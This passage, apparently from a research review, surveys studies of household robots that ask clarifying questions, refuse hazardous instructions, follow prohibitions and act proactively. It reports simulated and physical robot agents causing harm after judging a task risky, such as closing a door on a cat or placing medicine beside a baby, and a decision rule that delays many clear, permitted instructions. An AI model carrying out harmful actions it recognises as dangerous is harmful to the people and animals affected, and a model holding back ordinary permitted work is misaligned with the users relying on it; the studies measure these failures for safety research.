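In the trial, the robot avoided a laptop, although the person had only avoided a drill. The robot relied on general knowledge to decide how far to generalise from the person's behaviour. One change in route is consistent with several preferences, including "avoid tools", which would have let the robot walk over the laptop. The robot had also learned to walk across a pair of trousers, which many people would mind.

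To decide whether to ask, the system calculates the *entropy* of the explanations, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread among them:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of explanation i, and the robot asks a question when H is 1 or more. If one explanation has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, H is about 0.33 (using natural logarithms), so the robot goes ahead without asking. If four explanations are equally likely, H is about 1.39, so it asks.

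This rule depends on GPT-4's output being uncertain when its best guess could be wrong. Suppose the person avoided the drill because it belonged to a neighbour, but GPT-4 assigned a high probability to the reason being that the drill was electronic. The entropy would be low, so the robot would adopt the wrong preference without asking. It might then walk over the neighbour's wooden guitar.

The inferred preferences helped in simulation, but the advantage was statistically significant in only four of nine scenarios. Peng and colleagues then tested asking 12 people about preferences that general knowledge can't supply, such as a favourite food. Robots that used the people's answers succeeded more often than robots that used GPT-4's best guess, but the researchers tested significance only against a version that ignored preferences. Every participant described a preference in every scenario,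 so the study measures how much an answer helps but not how often a robot would need one.

### Choosing which question to ask

Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, measure both the number of questions and what they gain. Their robot puts groceries in a fridge after two demonstrations, which often fit several different preferences. It works in four steps:

1. A language model proposes five preferences that fit both demonstrations. The robot treats them as equally likely.
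2. The robot makes a plan to suit each preference.
3. It checks whether any one plan is good enough whichever preference turns out to be right. If so, it stops asking and uses that plan.
4. Otherwise, it chooses the yes-or-no question that should reduce its uncertainty most, updates the probabilities after the answer, and returns to step 3.

A language model writes the possible questions by comparing the preferences two at a time. It also estimates how a person with each preference would answer, which lets the robot update the probabilities.

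A plan is good enough if

Σ P(θᵢ) × (best score under θᵢ − this plan's score under θᵢ) ≤ 0.07

where θᵢ is one of the five preferences, P(θᵢ) is its probability, and a plan's score is the share of objects that it puts where that preference requires. Suppose a plan for ten groceries suits four of the preferences perfectly but misplaces three objects under the fifth, while another plan would misplace none. The expected shortfall is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the robot goes ahead. If the plan misplaced four objects, the shortfall would be 0.08 and the robot would ask.

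This spares people questions whose answers would hardly change the plan. But the rule gives every misplaced object the same weight, whether it is a box of eggs put where they will get crushed or yoghurt on the wrong shelf. A rule based on how much harm each mistake would do, like the one for the jigsaw, would have the robot ask about the eggs sooner.

In 100 simulated cases, Wang and colleagues compared this method with three others.

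| Method | Average number of questions | Preference correct |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the demonstrations, as TidyBot does | 0 | 35% |
| Let a language model decide what to ask and when to stop | About 7.7 | 39% |
| The same, but starting from a set of possible preferences | About 4 | 43% |
| APRICOT | 2.15 | 58% |

About two well-chosen questions gained 23 points, while nearly eight poorly chosen ones gained four. The language model in the second row tended to ask about every possible preference for a category until it ran out of questions. In the third row, the model stopped earlier but sometimes misread the answer. So simply telling a robot to ask when in doubt may annoy people without teaching it much.

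APRICOT still got 42% of the preferences wrong. It assumes that one of its five suggestions is equivalent to the true preference. If none is, the user's answers can only help it choose among wrong ones. The users in this test were language models answering from a written preference. Real people may misunderstand a question, or may not have thought about where they want the peppers until the robot asks.

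### Deciding whether to ask at all

APRICOT assumes that the robot should do the job in some form. Derner's CATWAY also lets the robot refuse. CATWAY starts with a table of how bad each response would be for each kind of instruction.

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A language model classifies the instruction ten times and rates how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is. A formula fitted to 432 labelled household instructions turns these answers into a probability for each column. The aim is for the probabilities to be *calibrated*, which means that of all the instructions with an 80% probability of being clear, about 80% should really be clear. CATWAY then picks the response with the lowest expected cost. With the costs in the table, it carries out an instruction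 only if

p(clear) > 5 × p(ambiguous) + 2 × p(infeasible) + 18 × p(unsafe)

The robot needs to be more than 83% sure that the instruction is clear if the only alternative is that it is ambiguous, and about 95% sure if the alternative is that it is unsafe.

Derner tested this on 441 other household instructions with three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step. On average, CATWAY asked questions about 29% of the instructions, compared with 23% when the same models were simply prompted to choose a response. The average penalty per instruction fell from 0.83 with the simple prompt to 0.28 with CATWAY, but CATWAY carried out only 72% of the clear instructions straight away, compared with 92%. Preventing dangerous actions can account for less than 0.01 of the reduction in penalty, because the models with the simple prompt carried out only one unsafe instruction in 852 decisions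 across all the tests.

The simple prompt used one model answer per decision, and CATWAY used 11. Stating the costs in the prompt also took one answer and reduced the average cost to 0.57, so listing the costs is not enough for the model to use them well.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't reliably measure its uncertainty. In the data that Derner used to fit the formula, all ten answers agreed for 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the model. Gemma 4 without reasoning classified 199 of the test instructions as clear in all ten answers, and 38 of those classifications were wrong according to Derner's labels. A robot that asked only when its answers disagreed would have carried out all 38 instructions. CATWAY therefore adds the ratings, which can indicate some ambiguity or risk even when the ten answers agree.

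These gains depend on the penalties Derner chose, and a household that hated interruptions would choose different ones. All the tests used text, and the replies to the robot's questions were scripted. Derner also left out ambiguous instructions that involved choosing between interchangeable pieces of tableware, because a sensible assistant would just pick one. That judgement relies on general knowledge, and someone who prefers a particular mug might disagree with it.

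The main limitation for side effects is that CATWAY classifies the instruction as a whole. "Clear the dining table" has one obvious meaning, so a robot could correctly classify it as clear and still put the jigsaw back in its box. To protect the jigsaw, the robot would have to consider each object the instruction affects.

### Questions about objects and about rules

A robot can learn where many objects go by asking about a rule, such as where vegetables go, but the answer may leave out exceptions. It can find an exception by asking about a single object, but a home has too many objects to ask about each one.

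*EgoAsk* (2026) describes a robot that asks about particular objects, one question at a time, such as how the user wants a certain blue cup cleaned. Its instructions tell the model not to assume who owns an object or what the robot may do with it. They also tell it to record whom an answer applies to, because the person who answers may not be the owner. In a shared home, for example, one resident might let the robot move another's papers.

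In *CLARA*, Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) start from vague requests such as "organize the desk". They say models tend to overestimate how well they understand such requests. Their system asks questions until it has a detailed description of the arrangement, then shows the user a picture of the result. The picture may protect some things better than the questions do, because the user can notice that a half-finished scale model is missing from the desk in the picture even if neither she nor the robot thought to mention it.

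## Robots in action: whether the right judgement prevents the side effect

To leave a vase undisturbed, a robot has to notice it in the middle of another job, judge that it matters there, and turn that judgement into safe movements. Asking a language model about a scene mostly tests the judgement. For example, when Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the Lego sports car, they gave it the car's name and a list of actions, so it didn't have to pick out the car while clearing a desk.

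Asking a model whether a task is risky can also direct its attention to risks. When the model has to close a microwave, it may look only for the door.

The lamp whose cord has caught on a glass pitcher shows why it helps to separate these failures. Tsai and colleagues call it a grounding failure if the robot doesn't register that the cord runs round the pitcher's handle. If the robot does register this but still drags the pitcher off the table, the error came later, when it predicted the effect of moving the lamp or controlled its arm. The pitcher breaks either way, so an experimenter who only counts breakages can't tell which problem to fix.

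### A test with household hazards

Chang and colleagues gave models the same scenes twice, once as a question and once as a task to carry out. They took their hazards from housing and product safety standards and from home-insurance surveys. After dropping hazards that a robot arm couldn't cause or their simulator couldn't show, they built 91 hazardous scenes and added 12 safe ones that call for similar actions.

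A VLM agent controlling the simulated arm can choose up to three actions at a time. Its general instructions say that the setting is a real home and that the arm shouldn't touch objects unrelated to the task, but don't mention safety. For each hazardous scene, Chang and colleagues used three rewordings of the original instruction, which disguise the dangerous object, add an everyday reason for the task, or do both.

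The simulator records harm if the dangerous state occurs at any moment, for example if a tissue box rests on a lit burner. An episode without harm counts as a safe refusal if the agent declined because of the danger, and as a failure otherwise. Three people who watched 100 recordings agreed with the simulator on 98 of them.

For the question, the agent saw the same image and instruction but didn't control the arm. It only had to say whether carrying out the instruction would pose a safety risk.

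In all 91 scenes, finishing the task causes the harm, so the only safe response is to decline. A person asked to close a microwave with a cat in the way would probably move the cat first, but the scoring has no category for that. The test therefore measures whether a robot will refuse a harmful job, but not whether it can do an ordinary job carefully, which is what most side effects depend on.

### Knowing about the cat and hitting it anyway

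GPT-6 Astra's attempt to close that microwave is the clearest example of the gap between judgement and action. When asked, it said that closing the door near the cat was risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat, but it closed the door and hit the cat.

The table shows the results for all twelve VLM agents, as percentages. The first four columns of figures cover the hazardous scenes.

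| Model | Called the task risky when asked | Refused | Failed | Caused harm | Completed the safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 | 26.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 4.0 | 23.8 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9 | 59.3 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 83.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 4.0 | 39.2 | 86.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7 | 24.9 | 28.2 | 46.9 | 44.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 23.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 |
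| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.7 | 10.6 | 35.2 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5 | 8.4 | 22.0 | 69.6 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5 | 7.0 | 25.6 | 67.4 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7 | 3.3 | 93.8 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.0 | 0.4 | 92.3 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.8 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 16.5 | 33.3 |

GPT-6 Astra called 89.0% of the tasks risky and caused harm in 39.2%. These add up to 128.2%, so it must have done both in at least 28.2% of the tasks. It therefore called the task risky in at least 72% of the cases where it caused harm. For GPT-6 Luna, the same calculation gives at least 93%.

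The last column helps distinguish caution from incompetence. Qwen3-VL-235B caused the least harm, but it could hardly do anything, including the safe tasks. A capable model that ignored danger would presumably cause harm about as often as it completed safe tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Luna come close to this. The danger clearly changed what the robot did under Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, which completed safe tasks about three to four times as often as they caused harm.

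The gap between how often the models call a task risky when asked and how often they refuse to do it is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Someone can agree that a task poses a safety risk and still think it worth doing with care, so it is easier to answer "yes" than to refuse the task. Chang and colleagues also report the answers only for hazardous tasks. A model that called everything risky would score 100%, so without the answers for the safe scenes we can't tell how well the models distinguish hazardous tasks from safe ones. But the three annotators judged every hazardous instruction harmful, so the agents should have refused all of them.

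Harm was more common when the agents had to find the danger in the image. They caused harm in 49.7% of episodes in scenes where the original instruction sounds ordinary, compared with 34.4% where the wording gives a partial clue and 25.2% where it states the harm outright. Rewording the instructions with disguises and excuses made little difference. The original instructions led to harm 37.5% of the time and the reworded ones 37.4%.

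### What the agents overlooked

The kind of hazard mattered more.

| Hazard | Example | Refused | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Medicine next to food | 6.7% | 61.1% |
| Property damage | A hot pan on a keyboard | 18.9% | 43.6% |
| Collisions and falls | A door closing on a kitten | 32.7% | 29.8% |
| Heat contact | A hot pan on a hand | 41.3% | 29.5% |
| Fire | A tissue box on a lit burner | 27.3% | 28.3% |
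| Electrical | A metal tool in a socket | 54.7% | 8.6% |

Even the best agents did badly on poisoning. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 94.7% of the poisoning scenes but in none of the heat scenes, and roughly four fifths of the harm Claude Fable 5.2 caused was poisoning. In these tasks, the robot is asked to put closed medicine bottles or cleaning products beside food or within reach of a baby or kitten. Fashae and colleagues had suggested that common sense rules out this kind of placement. The agents presumably know to avoid it, but they mentioned the danger in only 7.8% of these episodes.

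Chang and colleagues used the short thoughts that agents write after choosing their actions to classify the 1,224 harmful episodes:

- In 48.7%, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard.
- In 8.7%, it mentioned them but got them wrong, for example by calling the baby a doll.
- In 26.2%, it described them correctly but showed no sign of seeing a danger. One agent planned to put something "just left of the baby".
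- In 16.3%, it saw a danger and went ahead anyway.

The first two groups roughly correspond to not noticing, and the third to not judging that the object matters. The fourth includes errors of judgement as well as apparent failures to carry the judgement into movement. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby". It moved as intended, but it was guarding against a collision, when the danger was poisoning. GPT-6 Astra's plan for the cat was also partly a misjudgement, because there was no careful way to close that door.

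An agent's thoughts are imperfect evidence of what it noticed, because it writes them after deciding what to do and may have noticed the cat without mentioning it. When asked, most agents recognised the danger in nearly all of these scenes, so they could evidently see the objects. The first group may therefore consist mostly of agents that weren't checking for hazards while they worked.

A change to the instructions supports this explanation. When Chang and colleagues reminded the agents that people, babies and animals in the images were living beings, harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4% and refusals rose from 27.3% to 36.6%. The agents could already see almost everything the reminder told them. Having them reason briefly before acting didn't help (41.0% harm, compared with 39.5% without reasoning).

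The agents paid less attention to objects than to babies and kittens. They failed to mention the victim or the hazard in 15% to 17% of harmful episodes when the victim was a baby or a kitten, in 70% when there was no living victim, and in 82% when the harm was property damage. This is the most relevant result for a robot that must leave people's belongings alone, because the things it might disturb are mostly vases, papers and jigsaws. The damage in these scenes is also obvious, and an agent that overlooks a keyboard under a hot pan seems unlikely to notice that someone has left a book open at a particular page.

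### Refusals on a physical robot

All of this happened in a simulator, but *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found much the same gap on a physical robot. Six models refused 72% of harmful requests in text, 19% when they controlled a simulated arm and 18% over 612 trials with a real one. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and GPT-6 Sol refused 76%, but neither refused in any of their 201 trials with the real arm.

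In one comparison, models answering in text refused a task involving a burner in 51 of 70 samples, one involving a toaster in 53 and one involving a brick in 68. When controlling the robot arm, they never refused any of the three. The models received the same list of objects in both cases, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

Models also sometimes refuse a task when controlling a robot that they would accept in text. Two Claude models agreed to every text request for a task involving a doll, yet models controlling a robot refused that task more than any other. A model's answers in conversation can therefore overstate or understate how often it will refuse when controlling a robot. The study used only five hand-picked tasks, so its percentages don't estimate how often a household robot would refuse dangerous work.

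### VLAs cause more harm as they improve

Chang and colleagues counted a VLA as declining if its gripper stayed within 3 cm of the start and touched nothing. Seven of the eight VLAs never did this, and OpenVLA did it in 4.4% of hazardous episodes. OpenVLA also completed none of the safe tasks, so caution probably doesn't explain why it stayed still.

Three of the eight are versions that Chang and colleagues trained further on harmless demonstrations with the same kinds of objects. These versions became better at the safe tasks but more harmful in the other tasks.

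| VLA | Safe tasks completed, before and after | Hazardous episodes with harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.0% → 16.7% | 1.1% → 11.0% |
| π₀ | 0.0% → 33.3% | 2.0% → 13.8% |
| π₀.₅ | 19.4% → 38.9% | 19.0% → 34.6% |

For π₀.₅, the two rates are almost equal before and after, as if the danger made no difference. A version of π₀.₅ that other researchers had trained for safety caused harm in 20.9% of episodes, slightly more than the ordinary version. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that these VLAs are still too clumsy for the test to show much about their judgement. But the results are a reason not to treat a low harm rate as a sign of safety, because the rate may rise when the robot learns to do its job.

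### When someone states the prohibition

Perhaps the simplest remedy is to tell the robot what to leave alone. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a VLA would follow such an instruction. The team trained π₀.₅ on 500 demonstrations of ten household tasks with a real arm, then gave it five instructions that each contained an exclusion. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the task and respected the exclusion.

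| Instruction | Successes out of 50 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Put meat and vegetables on the plates without mixing them | 9 | 40 |
| Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks | 4 | 47 |
| Put everything on the table into the cabinet except the diamond | 1 | 50 |
| Put a bowl into the microwave, except the steel one | 0 | 48 |
| Hand over a piece of tableware, but not the knife | 17 | 37 |
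| All five | 31 of 250 (12.4%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) |

Before retraining, the same policy succeeded in 91.6% of trials with ordinary instructions, so it could already make the movements. Success with the diamond depended heavily on wording. The robot succeeded in 22 of 25 trials when told to clear the table "leaving the diamond on the table", a phrase from its training, but in only 1 of 50 when the wording was "except the diamond".

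To find out why, Li and colleagues blocked different ways the instruction could influence the arm. Preventing the part of the model that generates movements from using the words directly made little difference. But when the words couldn't influence how the model represented the image, the model could no longer distinguish an acceptable instruction from a forbidden one. The instruction therefore seems to work mainly by changing which parts of the image stand out. Mentioning a diamond presumably makes it stand out, even in an instruction to leave it alone.

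Their remedy, NegaAlign, adds small layers to the model and leaves the rest unchanged. It works as follows:

1. The researchers match each prohibition with an ordinary instruction that satisfies it and one that violates it. "Any food except the chips" goes with "the hamburger" and "the chips".
2. An unchanged copy of the model processes the same image with each ordinary instruction. The places where the two results differ most show which parts of the image matter.
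3. The new layers learn to make the prohibition affect those parts of the image as the acceptable instruction does.
4. A gate learns to switch the layers off when an instruction contains no prohibition.

NegaAlign required no demonstrations of robots obeying prohibitions. The robot still handed over the knife in 21 of 25 trials when asked for it, so it had not simply learned to avoid certain objects. In simulation, NegaAlign raised π₀.₅'s success rate with prohibitions from 2.6% to 88.5%, about the same as training on new demonstrations (88.6%).

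However, the robot was trained and tested on the same five prohibitions. The experiment shows that a VLA can learn to connect an unfamiliar sentence to something it already knows how to do, but not that the robot would respond correctly to "except the passport" if it had never trained on that exclusion.

The study also bears only indirectly on things that people don't mention. A robot told only to clear the table has to work out for itself that the diamond should stay, using general knowledge or evidence from the home. The study leaves out that step and tests the next one, which is acting on an instruction that names the exception. A language model could correctly decide that the diamond should stay and pass this on as "put everything away except the diamond", and the robot could still put the diamond in the cabinet.

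Rewriting the instruction in positive terms doesn't reliably solve this. Li and colleagues had a small VLM rewrite instructions before passing them to π₀.₅, and only 55.7% of the simulated trials with prohibitions succeeded. In one case, the VLM turned "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate". A stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the robot would still depend on the rewrite keeping every exception.

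Another approach is to enforce the judgement separately from the movements. Tsai and colleagues describe a safety filter that constrained a real robot arm differently when it was carrying a cup of water than when it was carrying a dry sponge. They also describe CORE, a system that infers rules from camera images, marks the areas those rules cover and keeps the robot within safe boundaries. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, CORE's remaining failures all came from misunderstanding the situation or misplacing a boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. Thirty trials are few, but this suggests that a separate enforcement system can make a robot act on a correct judgement. The robot would still have to notice the risk and judge it correctly, so the system wouldn't save the pitcher if no rule covered the cord.

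### Robots that act without being asked

The risk of side effects grows when a robot chooses its own jobs, because it might move any object in the home. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, study a robot that watches a resident's routine and tries to move things before the resident needs them. It might put a bowl on the table before breakfast. If it guesses wrong, the resident has to deal with the result.

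Earlier studies tested such robots on fixed records of what people had done. This makes a robot look better than it is because the person in the record never has to look for a missing bowl, and one mistake can't lead to another. Patel and Chernova instead let the robot's moves change a simulated home. The residents' routines come from patterns that researchers had crowdsourced, which gives three households over several weeks. Patel and Chernova used two kinds of resident:

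- A scripted resident sticks to the routine. She skips a step if the robot has already done it, and fetches an object from wherever the robot left it if she needs it.
- The other resident is GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. It sees what the robot has moved and what the resident plans to do over the next two hours. It then accepts the move, undoes it, or takes the object to where the resident will need it.

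Two older systems, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, scored 0.63 and 0.68 on the fixed records, where 1 is perfect. When the language model played the resident, they scored 0.22 and 0.002.

The next table shows how much work each robot saved or caused, as a percentage of the moves the resident would have made alone. "Net saved" is the moves the robot spared the resident minus the moves she made to undo its work. "Disrupted" counts moves she still had to make, but from the wrong starting place.

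| Robot | Language-model resident: net saved | Disrupted | Scripted resident: net saved | Disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| STREAK | −159.9 | 10.6 | 20.3 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o mini without extra structure | −174.5 | 62.1 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| GAP, the new method | 17.7 | 11.7 | 30.8 | 10.1 |
| A robot that knows the resident's next moves | 44.4 | 8.2 | 51.3 | 8.8 |

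On a day when the resident would normally move things 68 times, a score of −174.5% would mean about 119 extra moves. Yet the same kind of robot appears to save work when the resident is scripted. The scripted resident never undoes anything, so her net saving can't fall below zero. If the robot moves a photograph she wasn't going to touch, she leaves it there and the robot's score doesn't drop. A test with this kind of resident can't detect most needless moves, which are the side effects in question.

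GAP does better partly because it learns the structure of the routine. GPT-4o mini sorts past moves into activities such as making breakfast, and other programs learn the usual steps of each activity and when it tends to happen. GAP also learns from correction by tracking which placements the resident accepts and not repeating one that she has just undone.

Even so, with the language-model resident, 38% of GAP's moves to help with an activity already under way were wrong, as were 47% of its moves to prepare for a later one. Patel and Chernova found that GAP saved the most work when it considered any move with a confidence above 0.1. Such a low threshold can be worthwhile when a mistake means about one extra move for the resident, as they assume, but not when it could ruin a jigsaw.

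GPT-4o mini's poor result is weaker evidence about general knowledge than it might seem. Patel and Chernova conclude that a language model's common sense doesn't by itself produce well-timed, personal help. But the robot they tested had up to two weeks of records, so it wasn't relying only on what the model had learned from text. Its prompt also asked for up to ten moves at a time, which may have encouraged it to do too much.

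GPT-4o mini also played the resident, so this comparison is between two copies of the same model, both relying on what it learned from text. The copies disagreed so often partly because only the resident could see the plan for the next two hours. Under the prompt, the resident also had to save effort, and to undo a move only if leaving it would do harm or she had no foreseeable use for the object. The prompt left out sentimental value, privacy and simply liking things where they were. Patel and Chernova cite earlier work to support using a language model in place of people, but they didn't compare its reactions with real people's, and they say that studies with real users should check them.

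The experiments with GAP also show that learning from the state of a home becomes harder once the robot starts moving things, because some of what it sees is its own work. A robot that finds a mug on the desk because it put the mug there yesterday might take this as evidence that the resident likes it there. In tests with the scripted resident, GAP saved 36.1% of moves when it had trained only on days before the robot started acting, and 30.8% when it also trained on later days. Discarding the rejected moves from the training data made performance worse. RLSP avoids this problem only because it uses a single observation of the home, taken before the robot has done anything.

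Robots may often intervene when they shouldn't. In *HomeLoop* (2026), which tests robots that work with smart devices in simulated homes, wrongful interventions generally outnumbered missed ones, though one model, Gemma, often failed to act when it should have. Most of the episodes took place in a single simulated house with simplified residents.

### Which failures each experiment can detect

The experiments test different parts of the path from seeing an object to leaving it alone.

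| Study | Failing to notice the object | Failing to judge that it matters | Failing to act on the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Yes, if the agent's written thoughts are a fair guide | Yes, from the same thoughts | Partly, because refusing is the only safe action |
| *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* | Partly, by giving text and robot versions the same object list | Yes, from refusals in text | Yes, but only as a failure to refuse |
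| Li and colleagues | No, the instruction names what to avoid | No, the instruction supplies the judgement | Yes |
| Patel and Chernova | No, the simulator reports where everything is | Yes, but only by a simulated resident's standards | No, the simulator carries out the chosen moves |

A result in one column doesn't establish a result in another. NegaAlign's 88.8% doesn't mean that a robot would notice a diamond nobody had mentioned, and a robot that correctly predicts which things a resident wants moved could still knock over a glass on the way.

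Tsai and colleagues suggest testing the lamp in pairs of scenes. The request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher would stay the same, but moving the lamp would pull the pitcher in only one scene. A robot that behaves identically in both has missed the cord or failed to act on it. Asking it about the cord separately would help show which. Chang and colleagues' safe scenes serve a similar purpose, but there are only 12 for 91 hazardous ones, so most hazardous scenes have no safe counterpart.

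### Evidence from lived-in homes

The evidence on whether robots act on good judgement currently comes only from simulations and laboratories. There seems to be no published record of how often robots disturb things in people's homes, apart from anecdotes such as the press reports about vacuum cleaners. *Failing Gracefully* (2026), a study of sudden breakdowns in household robots, describes the scarcity of data from real service robots as a major bottleneck and uses simulated breakdowns instead.

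The closest evidence comes from field tests in other buildings. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes trials in which Schulze and colleagues had a wheeled robot carry items and messages in an elderly-care facility and a university office building. The robot completed 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80.0% of 40 at the other. These figures measure whether it finished its errands, so a run could count as a success even if the robot had knocked something over.

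Robots already on sale may not provide the missing evidence soon. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reports that 1X sells its humanoid NEO for $20,000, but that a person in a virtual-reality headset operates it. If NEO leaves a vase alone, the operator may have made that judgement, not the robot. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes start-ups that are only beginning to test humanoids for home use and cites experts who expect wider adoption to take years.

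Longer trials in homes would probably reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) makes this point about care robots and recommends that teams log errors from the start, such as missed docking attempts and dropped network connections. A log for side effects would also need to record what the robot moved and whether anyone put it back. This would give a real-world version of Patel and Chernova's count of undone moves, though it would miss changes that residents disliked but didn't bother to reverse.
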